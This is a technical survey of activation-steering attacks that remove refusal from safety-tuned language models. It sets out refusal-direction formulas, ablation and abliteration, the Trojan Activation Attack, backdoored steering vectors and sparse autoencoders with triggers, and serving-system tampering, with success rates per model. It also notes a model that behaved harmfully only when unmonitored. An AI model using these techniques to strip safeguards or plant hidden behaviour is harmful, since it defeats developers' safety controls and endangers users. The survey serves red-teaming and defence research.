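# Activation attacks on safety-tuned language models when the attacker has limited access to the model's internals

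## What is an activation attack, and what kinds of access can an attacker have?

Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons or malicious code. An activation attack bypasses this training by changing the numbers that the model computes between prompt and reply, so that it complies with a request it would have refused. Most other attacks rely on the wording of the prompt, which an activation attack leaves unchanged. The method grew out of interpretability research, the study of what the numbers inside a model represent, and its first demonstrations assumed that the attacker could read and alter everything inside the model. Few attackers have that much access to a model that somebody else runs. With less access, what they can do depends on how the computation works and which part of it they can reach.

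### From tokens to refusal

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that appears in much of this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer updates each token's vector twice. An attention step gathers information from that token and the ones before it and adds the result to the vector, and then a small neural network, the MLP, computes a further update and adds that as well. Leaving out some scaling, one layer does this:

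x̃ = x + Attention(x), then x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The model keeps one vector for each token, and every layer reads that vector and adds to it rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An activation is a vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer, and in most of the work below it is the value of the residual stream at that point. In a 32-layer model, a change to the stream at layer 12 reaches layers 13 to 32, and through attention it reaches the tokens that follow. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

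A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then safety-tune it by training it on example conversations and ratings of its replies until it declines harmful requests, which is called refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how much of the refusal mechanism is new after safety tuning. The study used OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from different stages of training. After tuning, the direction that separates refused from answered requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its counterpart before tuning (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), so safety tuning had created most of it. The decision to refuse is also concentrated at the token where the chat format gives way to the model's answer. At that token, the activations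 of four open models varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. When Reblitz-Richardson erased the refusal direction in OLMo-3, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while the model's performance at judging right from wrong barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). Reblitz-Richardson interprets refusal as a thin control on top of a model that still recognises what is wrong with the request, which would explain why refusal is so easy to remove.

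### The steering formula

The basic operation is an addition:

x' = x + c·v

Here x is an activation, v is a steering vector of the same length, and c is a number that sets the steering strength. The formula is not specific to safety. Researchers use it to make models more truthful or more cheerful, and Ramp Labs used it to build a public playground where visitors name a concept and chat with a model steered toward it. Researchers usually add the vector at every token position. Each new activation then depends on a history that steering has already altered, and the vector is added to that activation too (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*).

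The common recipe for v is the difference of means. The researcher runs a set of harmful requests through the model, records the activation at one layer and one token position (usually among the last tokens before the reply), and averages. The same procedure on harmless requests gives a second average, and

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

points from the harmless requests toward the harmful ones. Adding v makes refusal more likely. Subtracting it, which amounts to a negative c, makes refusal less likely, and that is the attack. The recipe requires somebody to read activations and the formula requires somebody to write them. An attacker with full access does both. An attacker who can do only one has to find a substitute for the other, and much of the research on limited access is about such substitutes.

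Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and its refusal direction is (1, 0), so only the first number affects refusal. The model refuses whenever that number exceeds 2. A harmful request produces the activation (3, 1), so the model refuses. The attacker then adds 1.5 times (−1, 0), which changes the activation to (1.5, 1). The first number is now below 2, so the model complies, while the second number, which might represent the topic of the request, is unchanged. Adding half as much would have left the first number at 2.25, and the model would still have refused. Adding any multiple of (0, 1) would not have affected the refusal and might have spoiled the answer. An attacker who can write to the model's activations but does not know the refusal direction faces roughly this problem.

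Real models have thousands of dimensions and no such clean threshold. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) pushed chat models more and more strongly toward refusal, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. A strong enough push in any direction also makes the output incoherent.

A second operation, directional ablation, removes the refusal component altogether instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. With r as the refusal direction scaled to length 1,

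x' = x − (x·r)r

In the example, this turns both (3, 1) and (30, 1) into (0, 1), so the attacker does not have to guess how large a change to make. But the size of the change depends on x, so the attack has to measure each activation inside the running model before changing it. An attacker who can only add a fixed vector cannot do this. An attacker who has the weights can make the effect permanent by editing the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they no longer write anything along r. Practitioners call this edit abliteration.

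### The refusal direction, and whether one is enough

The idea that refusal has its own direction goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and computed a difference-of-means direction for each. Ablating that direction at all layers led the models to answer harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it led them to refuse harmless ones. Together, these results make it hard to dismiss the direction as merely correlated with refusal. However, the study used only ablation to bypass refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested subtracting a direction as an attack alongside ablation, which is closer to what an attacker with less control over the model could do.

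Researchers have since disagreed about whether one direction is enough. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging, and found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, spread several reference points over the activations of harmful requests instead of taking a single average, and ablated two to seven directions at once. They reported the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a reply judged harmful, on 159 requests from the HarmBench test set. Ablating several directions gave a higher rate than ablating the single averaged direction on all eight models. The rate rose from 15% to 88% on Llama 3 8B and from zero to 59% on Llama 2 7B. It rose by less than six percentage points on Qwen2.5 3B, where one direction already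 reached 88%.

Part of that gap comes from differences in search effort. Piras and colleagues chose their combinations through as many as 512 trials, scored by an automatic judge on separate validation requests, while the plain average had no comparable search. On Gemma 2 9B, one direction from the gradient method reached 92%, against 39% for the average and 96% for several directions, so choosing a better direction accounted for most of the improvement. That was not the case on Llama 3 8B, where the gradient method reached only 32%. The baseline is also slightly uncertain, because Arditi and colleagues had reported 22.6% for Llama 2 7B and Piras and colleagues could not reproduce it.

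An attacker with many directions may still have few distinct controls, because different directions can have nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to requests too vague to answer. Typical pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, well below the 1.0 of identical directions. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals in nearly the same way, with differences mostly in the style of the refusal. Ablation separated them somewhat more. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, the ones that matter most to an attacker seeking harmful answers, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, impossible or addressed to it as if it were human.

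An attack's effect also depends on which token positions and layers the attacker can reach. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes two components of refusal in Gemma 2 9B that behave differently across the model's 42 layers. Among the three layers the study tried, ablating the component tied to refusals about the model itself had a moderate effect as early as layer 9. Ablating the component tied to harmful content did almost nothing at layer 9 but was effective by layer 20. An attacker who can reach only one early layer could therefore miss the component tied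 to harmful content.

The most recent evidence is in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026). Young edited an older and a newer release from each of four model families, plus a smaller pair, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused. The edits change weights rather than steering activations live, but those based on refusal directions use the same directions as steering. After these direction-based edits, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older one's, depending on the family. A model that resists one method may still be vulnerable to another. Gemma 4 31B refused 90% of the requests after a plain difference-of-means edit, as many as before it, but only 40% after a refined single-direction edit and 0.6% after an optimisation method that adjusts each targeted weight matrix without using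 directions. Young ran each combination of model and method only once on the larger models, and results varied widely between runs, so the individual figures are less reliable than the spread between methods.

One direction is enough to strip most refusals from some models but far from enough for others, and neither a model's size nor its age predicts which. An attacker with full access can try another method if the first fails, but an attacker with less access has to guess more, and has to find each additional direction that refusal depends on.

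### Six kinds of access

Studies often divide attackers into white-box attackers, who see everything inside the model, and black-box attackers, who see only text. Most cases of interest fall between the two. The table describes six kinds of access by what the attacker can read in the target model, what they can change, at which layers, and for how long.

| Access | Can read | Can change | Layers | Duration | Realistic holder |
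|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Weights and all activations | Weights and all activations | Any or all | One run, or permanently once the edited weights are saved | Owner of downloaded weights |
| Write-only | Replies | Activations, by adding a vector | Those the service opens, often one at a time | The request or session | Customer of a steering service |
| Read-only | Activations | Nothing inside the model | Those the tool records | No lasting effect | Outside auditor, or user of an activation viewer |
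| Text-only | Replies | The prompt | None directly | The conversation | Chat user |
| Supplied-file | The file, but nothing of the victim's runs | The file's contents, before release | Wherever the installer applies the file | Until somebody removes it | Contributor to a model-sharing site |
| Serving-system | Whatever the shared parts expose, perhaps nothing | Stored or moving data that feeds the activations | Those held in the shared memory or machine | One request, or as long as the altered data stays in use | Another tenant on the same hardware, or an insider at the host |

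Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access to it. They can record activations, compute a direction, test it, and keep the result. Young notes that many abliterated models are already available on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, and that free tools automate the edit. Access is much more limited for models that only their developer hosts. Goedecke, who writes a blog on software and AI, points out that people who use models through an ordinary API have neither the weights nor the activations that steering needs.

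Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, offers write access as a service. Users can upload their own steering vector with a layer and a default strength, then chat with the steered model. Besides adding the vector to the model's activations, they can rescale or cap the part of an activation that lies along it. The platform also shows which internal features respond to a user's own text, so its users can read as well as write, which is more than write-only access.

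A provider can narrow access further. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered hosted steering of Llama 3.3 70B under the name Ember. The service was built on sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that split an activation into many features, each meant to stand for one concept. According to Goodfire's *our approach to safety*, the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and filtered both what users sent and what the model returned. Because the filter on replies checks the finished text separately from the activations, a vector that defeats the model's refusal does not by itself defeat the filter.

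Read-only access is harmless without some further channel, since an auditor who can watch activations but send nothing to the model cannot affect it. It becomes dangerous when the same person can also write prompts, because the activations show which wording moves the model away from refusal, even when that wording has not yet succeeded. A chat user with text access alone sees only the reply, and Mishra and colleagues proved that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered internal state. However, the developer may have changed the model's behavior since first tuning it. *Steering Externalities* (2026) considers text-only attackers facing a model that its developer steers for a benign purpose, such as better-formatted output. These attackers cannot see or control the steering vector, but they may benefit from it.

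An attacker with supplied-file access finishes their work before the victim loads the file. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) reports that Hugging Face and similar platforms already host many ready-made steering vectors, which people download and load like plugins. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026), the attacker publishes a vector together with the texts that produced it and a recommended strength. A careful user recomputes the vector from the texts, checks that the texts look natural, tries the advertised effect, and installs the vector. A harmful vector can pass all three checks if the attacker has hidden the harm in the texts' choice of words. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who instead supplies a sparse autoencoder, which the victim inserts at one layer. This attacker cannot change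 the language model's weights or the victim's code and has no contact with the system after publication.

The least familiar kind of access is to the serving system, the computers that run the model. They keep working data in memory that several users' requests may share. The most important part is the KV cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model need not compute them again. Later tokens use these keys and values through attention, so an attacker who changes them also changes later activations, without calling a steering function. Large models also run across several machines, and an attacker who controls one machine has access only to the layers on it.

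These categories describe the attacker's access to the target, but an attacker may have much more access to a similar model. A surrogate model is one that the attacker fully controls and uses to prepare an attack on another model. For example, if a steering service runs an open-weight model, a customer can download the same weights, compute a steering vector with full access, and upload it. Being unable to see the model's internals through the service then hinders the customer very little. It hinders them much more when the hosted model is private and the best surrogate is a different model, whose activation space may not line up with the target's.

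### Two aims

An attacker may want forbidden answers for themselves, or may want to make a model misbehave when other people use it. The same steering vector might serve both goals, but they require very different kinds of access.

A user who wants answers the model would normally refuse to give controls the prompt, reads the reply, and needs the attack to work only in that one session, without deceiving anyone. If steering makes the model clumsy or stops it from refusing anything, the user can tolerate this or try again with weaker steering. Full access to a downloaded model suits this user best, but activation attacks also add the least there, because the same person can edit the weights, fine-tune the model, or download a copy whose refusals someone else has already removed. Limited access matters to this user mainly when the hosted model is more capable than any model available for download.

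An attacker who targets other people gains nothing from controlling a private copy of the model until some part of it ends up in the victim's system. This usually requires a file that the victim installs or a part of the serving system that the victim shares. The change must then keep working in the attacker's absence, on prompts they did not write and will never see, and the model must still do its ordinary work well enough that nobody investigates. If an always-on change would show up in the first routine test, the attacker may need a trigger, which is an input or condition that switches the hidden behaviour on. Ahlers and colleagues include these requirements in their attacker's goals. The altered autoencoder must leave the victim's existing workflow intact and limit the disruption to ordinary tasks, and in one version it acts only when a cue appears in the prompt.

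The second aim also covers attacks unrelated to refusal. Ahlers and colleagues' attack inserts a harmless line of code into programs that users ask for, and *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* is about steering for commercial gain. Such studies show whether a file can secretly change the behaviour of someone else's model, but not whether the same file could also overcome safety training, which is harder if the training resists. Wang and Shu's Trojan Activation Attack also fits this second aim. It was an early demonstration that injected steering vectors to make aligned models misbehave, although the attacker had direct access to the running model.

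### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of replies to a fixed list of harmful requests that a judge labels harmful. Judging the replies is the difficult part. The simplest method looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every reply without one as a success, so it measures only whether a refusal is missing. Because of this weakness, Arditi and colleagues reported two scores, one based on refusal phrases and one from a classifier that decided whether the reply was harmful.

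A reply without a refusal phrase may be compliance, gibberish, or a refusal in other words. A strong enough change to the activations readily produces gibberish. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, ablating the harm component at a late layer turned replies of the "I cannot provide" type into third-person warnings that the request was dangerous. A search for first-person refusals would count those warnings as compliance. A phrase search can also count compliance as refusal, when a model complies but adds a disclaimer that contains one of the phrases.

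Young compared phrase counts with an automatic judge called WildGuard on the first 100 tokens of each reply. The two methods gave nearly the same average refusal rate across 42 edited models, but for an individual model they differed by 7 points on average, in either direction. Their agreement on individual replies, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.73 for the untouched models and 0.40 after editing, while two language-model judges agreed at 0.82. Phrase counting is therefore less reliable on models that an attack has altered. WildGuard's accuracy on edited models is also unverified, because nobody has checked it against human labels on them.

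Success rates should also be compared with how often a model gives harmful replies without an attack. In tests by Piras and colleagues, that rate was 43% for Qwen 7B and zero for Llama 3 8B. Both models reached 88% under attack, an increase of 45 points for Qwen and 88 for Llama. The choice of requests can also change which model seems more resistant. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model Young tested kept 49 points more refusal than its predecessor on requests for malicious code, but 7 points less on the public test sets.

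A reply that a judge labels harmful may still be useless to the person who asked. Most judges check whether the text attempts the forbidden task, and few check whether following it would work. Young cites an experiment in which removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but barely improved its ability, with its score on a security task rising only from 0.46 to 0.50.

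## What did the first attacks assume, and how well did they work?

*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024), one of the first activation attacks, tried to undo the safety training of Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5, two families of open chat models from 2023, without retraining the models or changing the user's prompt. It already ran into the problem that a model can stop refusing without giving a helpful reply.

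Wang and Shu assume an attacker who has full access to a downloaded model but little money. The attacker cannot afford fine-tuning (training the weights further on new examples), and so cannot plant bad behaviour through poisoned training data. Hand-written jailbreak prompts don't help either, because the attack has to work on whatever other people type. Instead, the attacker changes the model's activations and offers the altered model to the public through a web API, an application or a model-sharing site. Wang and Shu tried to produce four kinds of misbehaviour this way: false answers, toxic text about minority groups, biased descriptions of people, and compliance with harmful requests.

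### How the attack builds its vector

The common recipe for a steering vector compares harmful requests with harmless ones. Wang and Shu compared answers. For each prompt they took one answer from the target model and a worse one from a teacher, a model without safety training, such as the plain Llama 2 from which Meta made the chat version. They recorded the activations that went with each answer at one layer and averaged the differences:

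z = average over all prompts of (a_target − a_teacher)

The vector z points from the teacher's behaviour toward the target's, so the attacker subtracts it.

Wang and Shu tried two prompt formats. In the freeform format, the model answers the request. In the choice format, the prompt lists both answers as options A and B, which concentrates the difference between them in a single token, the letter of the chosen option. The choice format needs only text from the teacher, so the teacher can be an unrelated model. For the tests on bias, Wang and Shu used Falcon 7B as the teacher. Its activation vectors differ in length from Llama's, so they could not have subtracted one from the other.

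The next step is to pick a layer. When Wang and Shu plotted the activations of refusing and complying answers in Llama 2 7B Chat, the two kinds lay mixed together at layer 7 but formed separate clusters at layer 10. They automated the choice by measuring, at each of the middle layers, how far the target's activations lie from the teacher's, and taking the layer with the greatest contrast. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

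D(a₊, a₋) = ½ KL(a₊ ‖ m) + ½ KL(a₋ ‖ m), where m = ½(a₊ + a₋)

Here a₊ comes from the target and a₋ from the teacher. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical.

High contrast at a layer does not guarantee that changing its activations will control refusal. Refusals also differ from compliant answers in tone, length and subject, and a layer could score highly because of those differences. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, activations that differed mainly in the second number would show high contrast, but changing that number would not stop the model from refusing.

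The last choice is the strength, which has to change the model's behaviour without making the text incoherent. Wang and Shu set a plausible range by reading outputs, then searched within it for the value that best combined misbehaviour with fluency. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Perplexity can detect gibberish but not answers that are fluent and useless.

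### What the attack achieved

Wang and Shu tested harmful requests from AdvBench, a list of about 500 requests for things such as malicious code and discriminatory text, and counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. With freeform prompts, the attack reduced Vicuna 7B's refusal rate from 81.92% to 1.73%, but Llama 2 7B Chat's only from 75.58% to 48.27%.

Llama 2's greater resistance to the freeform vectors may reflect more thorough training by Meta, and Wang and Shu do credit its training for its greater resistance on questions of fact. But Llama 2 was the easier target with vectors from the choice format, which cut its refusal rate from 76% to 23% and Vicuna's from 96% to only 54%. An attacker who had tried only the freeform version would have thought Llama 2 much safer than it was.

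The attack had a much stronger effect on toxic text than on factual answers. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 minority groups, Llama 2's share of toxic replies rose from 2.71% to 83% with freeform prompts. The model often put a disclaimer before the toxic text. On factual questions, the share of its answers that were both true and informative dropped by about ten percentage points.

Wang and Shu compared their attack with GCG, a 2023 method that uses a model's gradients to find text that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a harmful prompt. With GCG, Llama 2 still refused 16% of the time and Vicuna 2%. The activation attack matched GCG on Vicuna but did much worse on Llama 2, at least with freeform prompts. Wang and Shu suspected that their vector could not get past Llama 2's safeguards because the bad answers used to create it were too offensive and too unlike what the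 model normally wrote.

The comparison is rough, despite the decimal places. In the same table, Llama 2 refused 99% of requests after PEZ, another prompt attack, whereas Wang and Shu's own Llama 2 refused only about 76% with no attack. An attack is unlikely to have made the model that much more cautious, so the figures for the prompt attacks probably come from a different set-up in which the model refused more requests to begin with.

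Wang and Shu also note that the answers could lack practical value. When they asked a steered model for code to write spam emails, it produced some, but the code was plainly poor. They attribute this to the steering vector, which got past the refusal but may have made the model less useful. They did not measure how often this happened, so Vicuna's 1.73% refusal rate doesn't show how often its answers were useful.

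### Better vectors and better places to add them

Later work with full access improved on each step of this procedure. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* shows that a large set of paired answers is unnecessary, because a vector can be trained on a single prompt. The researchers used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to adjust each vector until the model was more likely to give a chosen answer to that prompt, or less likely to give its usual refusal. They then added the same vector while the model answered other harmful requests.

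On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, the best of 24 vectors reached an attack success rate of 96.9% on the HarmBench test set. Only three exceeded 70%, and the results depended heavily on which prompt the researchers had trained on. A test on Llama 3.1 8B, also from 2024, is better evidence of what an attacker could expect. The researchers trained one vector, tuned it on a handful of separate validation prompts, and reached 93.1% on the test set. Forcing the model's reply to begin with a compliant phrase, without steering, reached only 30%, which shows that the vector did more than make that opening more likely.

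The method also worked on behaviour unrelated to refusing users. The researchers tested it on a model already trained to choose harmful actions only when its prompt implied that nobody was watching. Adding a vector trained on a single prompt that implied monitoring switched 93.4% of the model's good choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it switched 83.4% of the harmful choices to good ones.

Training a vector on a single example reduces the data an attacker needs, but the attacker still needs just as much access to the model. Gradient descent requires running calculations backwards through the whole model, which is possible only with the weights or a very open interface to them.

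Where the vector is added also matters, because the same change can fade in one place and grow in another. *Steering in the Shadows* (Xu, Abaimov and colleagues, 2025) identifies a region of the residual stream where small, well-aimed changes grow as the model generates text. The method relies partly on the known tendency of many tokens to direct a large share of their attention to the marker at the very start of the text. A change at that marker can therefore affect everything after it.

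Their attack anchors the change at this starting marker and then concentrates a limited total amount of steering on the most sensitive layers and tokens. On several open-weight models, it produced large shifts toward malicious, sycophantic or made-up answers and a different emotional tone, while the text stayed coherent and the models kept their general ability. Xu and colleagues did not target refusal, so their results do not show how often the method would defeat safety training. But the results weaken the idea that an attacker must choose between a strong effect and readable text, because part of that trade-off comes from steering less sensitive layers and tokens.

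In *Activation Surgery*, Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026) used a harmless "twin" of each harmful request instead of a fixed vector. They wrote each twin to differ from the request by as few words as possible, then ran both through the model. At the last token of the prompt, they overwrote the parts of the harmful request's activation that differed most from the twin's, let the model compute the next layer from the altered activation, and repeated this layer by layer.

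This approach also has a strength problem. The model answers the harmless question if the attacker copies too much from the twin, and refuses if they copy too little. In between, it may answer the harmful question. To count these harmful answers, Jenny and colleagues ran each request under 32 settings, used GPT-4.1 to discard refusals and irrelevant replies, ranked the rest by pairwise comparison, and read the top three themselves. The human check was necessary because the automatic judge often accepted vague answers as usable.

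Jenny and colleagues obtained at least one substantive, usable answer for 32.8% of the AdvBench requests on Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model from 2025, compared with 7.1% without the attack. The rate was 39.8% for requests about cyberattacks and 24.1% for those about weapons and killing, where the model gave no usable answers without the attack. Allowing up to three twins per request raised the cyberattack rate to 69.1%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 96.9% for Gemma 2 because the two studies measured different things. Jenny and colleagues tested whether a person willing to spend time on one request could get a usable answer, so they checked the quality of the answers themselves. Their result also depends on how long that person keeps trying.

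Steering also works on masked diffusion models, which don't write from left to right but start with a reply made entirely of blanks and fill them in over several passes. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), steering reduced refusals by LLaDA, an open model of this kind, from about 98% to between zero and 16%, counted by key phrases. A separate safety classifier rated nearly all of the replies safe before the attack and as few as 16% to 25% safe afterwards. Because the two measures agree, it is less likely that steering merely changed the wording of the refusals.

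### Open models released in 2026

Most of these models are one to three years old, and developers have since changed their safety training. In *Autoresearch* (2026), the security researcher Matt Suiche reports the broadest run-time test on current models. He steered open-weight models from five developers by removing an adjustable amount of the refusal component while they ran, without changing their weights, and counted how many of 32 sensitive requests each model answered.

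| Model, tested by September 2026 | Answered without steering (of 32) | Answered with steering (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 32 |
| Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | 0 | 30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 26 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 1 | 26 |
| Hy4-preview (Tencent) | 1 | 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 12 |

With only 32 requests, a difference of two or three between models means little. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is large enough to take seriously, and model size does not explain it. Hy4-preview answered twice as many requests as GLM-5.3, though the two are similar in size, with 770 billion and 753 billion parameters. Stronger steering made GLM-5.3 answer fewer requests, which led Suiche to conclude that a single direction does not capture how this model refuses. The subject of the requests also mattered. On a separate set of 32 cybersecurity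 requests, GLM-5.3 went from 18 answers to all 32.

Several of the successes look weaker on a closer reading. Suiche first scored the GLM models on short replies. When he let them write longer ones and checked the text by hand, GLM-5.3-Flash's score fell from 21 to 16 and GLM-5.3's from 12 to 6, because the models began to answer but went back to refusing partway through. At the strength that produced Hy4-preview's score of 24, every reply ran on until it hit the length limit.

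Steering could also affect the models' judgement. Suiche gave them a short test of false or unsupported claims. Inkling-Small accepted none before steering and 5 of 13 afterwards, while the two Qwen models accepted none before or after. The damage to usefulness that Wang and Shu noticed in 2023 therefore still occurs in some 2026 models, but steering does not always cause it.

### Why steer a model whose weights you hold?

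The most serious objection to the Trojan Activation Attack is that its attacker has full access and so could fine-tune or edit the weights instead. This objection holds only if the premises about money and publication are wrong.

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker may have the model's weights. Anyone can download an open model, and *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) says that insiders and thieves might have the weights of a closed one.

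The premise that fine-tuning is expensive was doubtful even in 2023. Wang and Shu support it by citing the 2021 paper that introduced LoRA, a method for making fine-tuning cheap. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices, which the user can later merge into the model. Later evidence also casts doubt on the premise. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, in nine ways. They scored replies from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and rejected any attack that made the model lose more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test.

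Every model, including five with extra defences against tampering, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Full fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, LoRA 0.81, and fine-tuning with jailbreak-style examples 0.84. The one run-time attack in the comparison, which alters the model's internal representations while it answers, had a comparatively mild effect on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It was not a steering attack, so it is only indirect evidence of how a good steering vector would have ranked. Larger models were no harder to fine-tune. With 64 harmful examples, LoRA brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93.

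Fine-tuning can also badly damage a model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much ability the model could lose and sought the most harmful replies possible, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3 8B's knowledge score from 59% to 18%. An attacker who fine-tunes carelessly therefore faces the same trade-off as one who steers too strongly, though the best fine-tuning runs avoided it.

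An attacker who cannot afford fine-tuning can still edit the weights. According to Young, this kind of edit, called abliteration, needs only a few hundred prompts, one graphics processor and no training on harmful answers, which is roughly what computing a steering vector takes. Results on Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, allow a loose comparison. The unmodified model refused 90% of Young's harmful requests, and his best edit reduced this to 14%. A version that somebody else had already edited and published refused 1.4%, with almost no loss of general ability. Under Suiche's steering, the same model declined or failed to answer 6 of his 32 requests, or 19%. Young and Suiche used different requests and scoring, but these figures don't suggest that steering works better than an edited model that anyone can download.

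Suiche's best result depended on such an edit. A direction he derived himself got DeepSeek-V4-Flash to answer 19 of the 32 requests. The direction that got it to answer all 32 came from a copy of the model whose weights someone else had already abliterated.

The assumption that the attacker publishes the model does not favour steering either. An edited model is an ordinary set of weights that runs in any standard software, while a steered one needs an extra file and a program that adds the vector at the right layer. One of the defences Wang and Shu suggest is to check models for additional files. Users cannot inspect the files if the attacker runs the model behind an API, but then the attacker can serve edited weights as easily. A host who controls everything between the user and the model can also hide an altered prompt without much trouble, which weakens Wang and Shu's argument that steering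 saves the attacker from having to hide one.

Part of the case for steering is that it needs less hardware than fine-tuning. Computing an averaged vector requires only ordinary runs of the model, so anyone with enough hardware to use a model can also steer it, whereas training needs extra memory for gradients. The difference matters most for models the size of GLM-5.3. Suiche's steering files for the GLM models are also only two or three megabytes, which makes them far easier to share than a second copy of the weights. The lower hardware requirement is a good reason to choose steering over fine-tuning, but a much weaker reason to choose it over abliteration.

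Because steering leaves the weights untouched, the attacker can change its strength for each request, or turn it off, without making another copy of the model. More important, steering can succeed where replacing the weights is impossible. Jenny and colleagues ruled out fine-tuning in order to study an attacker who changes the computation as it runs. They point out that many servers already have tools for recording and altering activations, which engineers use for logging and debugging. Someone who can use those tools may not have permission to install a new model, so steering may be the only one of these methods open to them. The stored weights would also still match the developer's originals after the attack.

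## Can an attacker succeed who can change activations but not see them, or see them but not change them?

An attacker with write-only access cannot record the activations from which researchers usually compute a steering vector, so the simplest substitute is to guess one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering in a random direction sometimes makes a model answer a request it would have refused. An attacker with read-only access can see what the model computes while it refuses, but has to use that information to get an answer without changing the activations. There is less evidence that this works.

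### Random vectors

Korznikov and colleagues drew 1,000 random vectors and added them, one at a time, to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B. They tested each vector on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm. The models complied with none of the requests without this steering, but a random vector paired with a random request produced a harmful reply 4.6% of the time on Llama and 3.8% on Qwen. The steering was moderate in strength and lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than 1%.

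These figures come from a February 2026 revision. The first version, from September 2025, used stronger steering and reported 17% for Llama and 10% for Qwen, so the revised figures better reflect what happens when steering leaves the model usable.

The judge was another language model, Qwen3-8B. It counted a reply as harmful only if the reply carried out the request. It ignored disclaimers and always counted gibberish as safe. To check the judge, the researchers reviewed one reply it had labelled harmful for each of the 100 requests, and agreed with 94 of the labels. They did not look for harmful replies that the judge had missed, so the true rates could be higher. Since the judge had labelled at least one reply harmful for every request, and few of the labels checked were wrong, nearly every request must have drawn a harmful reply under at least one random vector.

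The attack worked far more often on some kinds of request than on others. On Llama, the rate was 13% for fraud and deception but only 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm. An attacker who keeps trying until one attempt works would need about 22 tries on average at a rate of 4.6%, and about 1,000 at 0.1%. In these experiments, the models always picked the most probable next token, so a vector that worked once on a request would work on it again.

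They also tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Each feature has a direction that a user can add like any other steering vector. The overall rate was again 4.6%. Of the 1,000 features, 817 got a harmful reply to at least one request and 353 to at least five. The best feature succeeded on 35 requests. (The first version reported 668 features and a best of 49, and one caption in the revision still has the figure 668.) The most effective features represented harmless concepts, such as verbs that express possibility.

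It is less clear whether features are more dangerous than random vectors. In the test on all 100 requests, the researchers added features at a later layer than random vectors, so the results are not directly comparable. They compared the two at the same layer and strength on a single request, for bomb-making instructions, where features succeeded 1 to 4 percentage points more often.

A feature that worked on one kind of request was often no more likely than average to work on another. The attacker therefore has to start a new search for each request, and the provider cannot show that a feature is safe to offer by testing it on a handful of harmful requests.

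### Why a random push works at all

If refusal in Llama depended only on the direction that Arditi and colleagues found, random vectors ought to do very little. Llama 3.1 8B has activations of 4,096 numbers. Take a random vector u of length 1 and measure it along 4,096 perpendicular axes, one of which is the refusal direction r. The squares of the 4,096 components add up to 1, so each is 1/4,096 on average, and the typical cosine between u and r is

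|u·r| ≈ 1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

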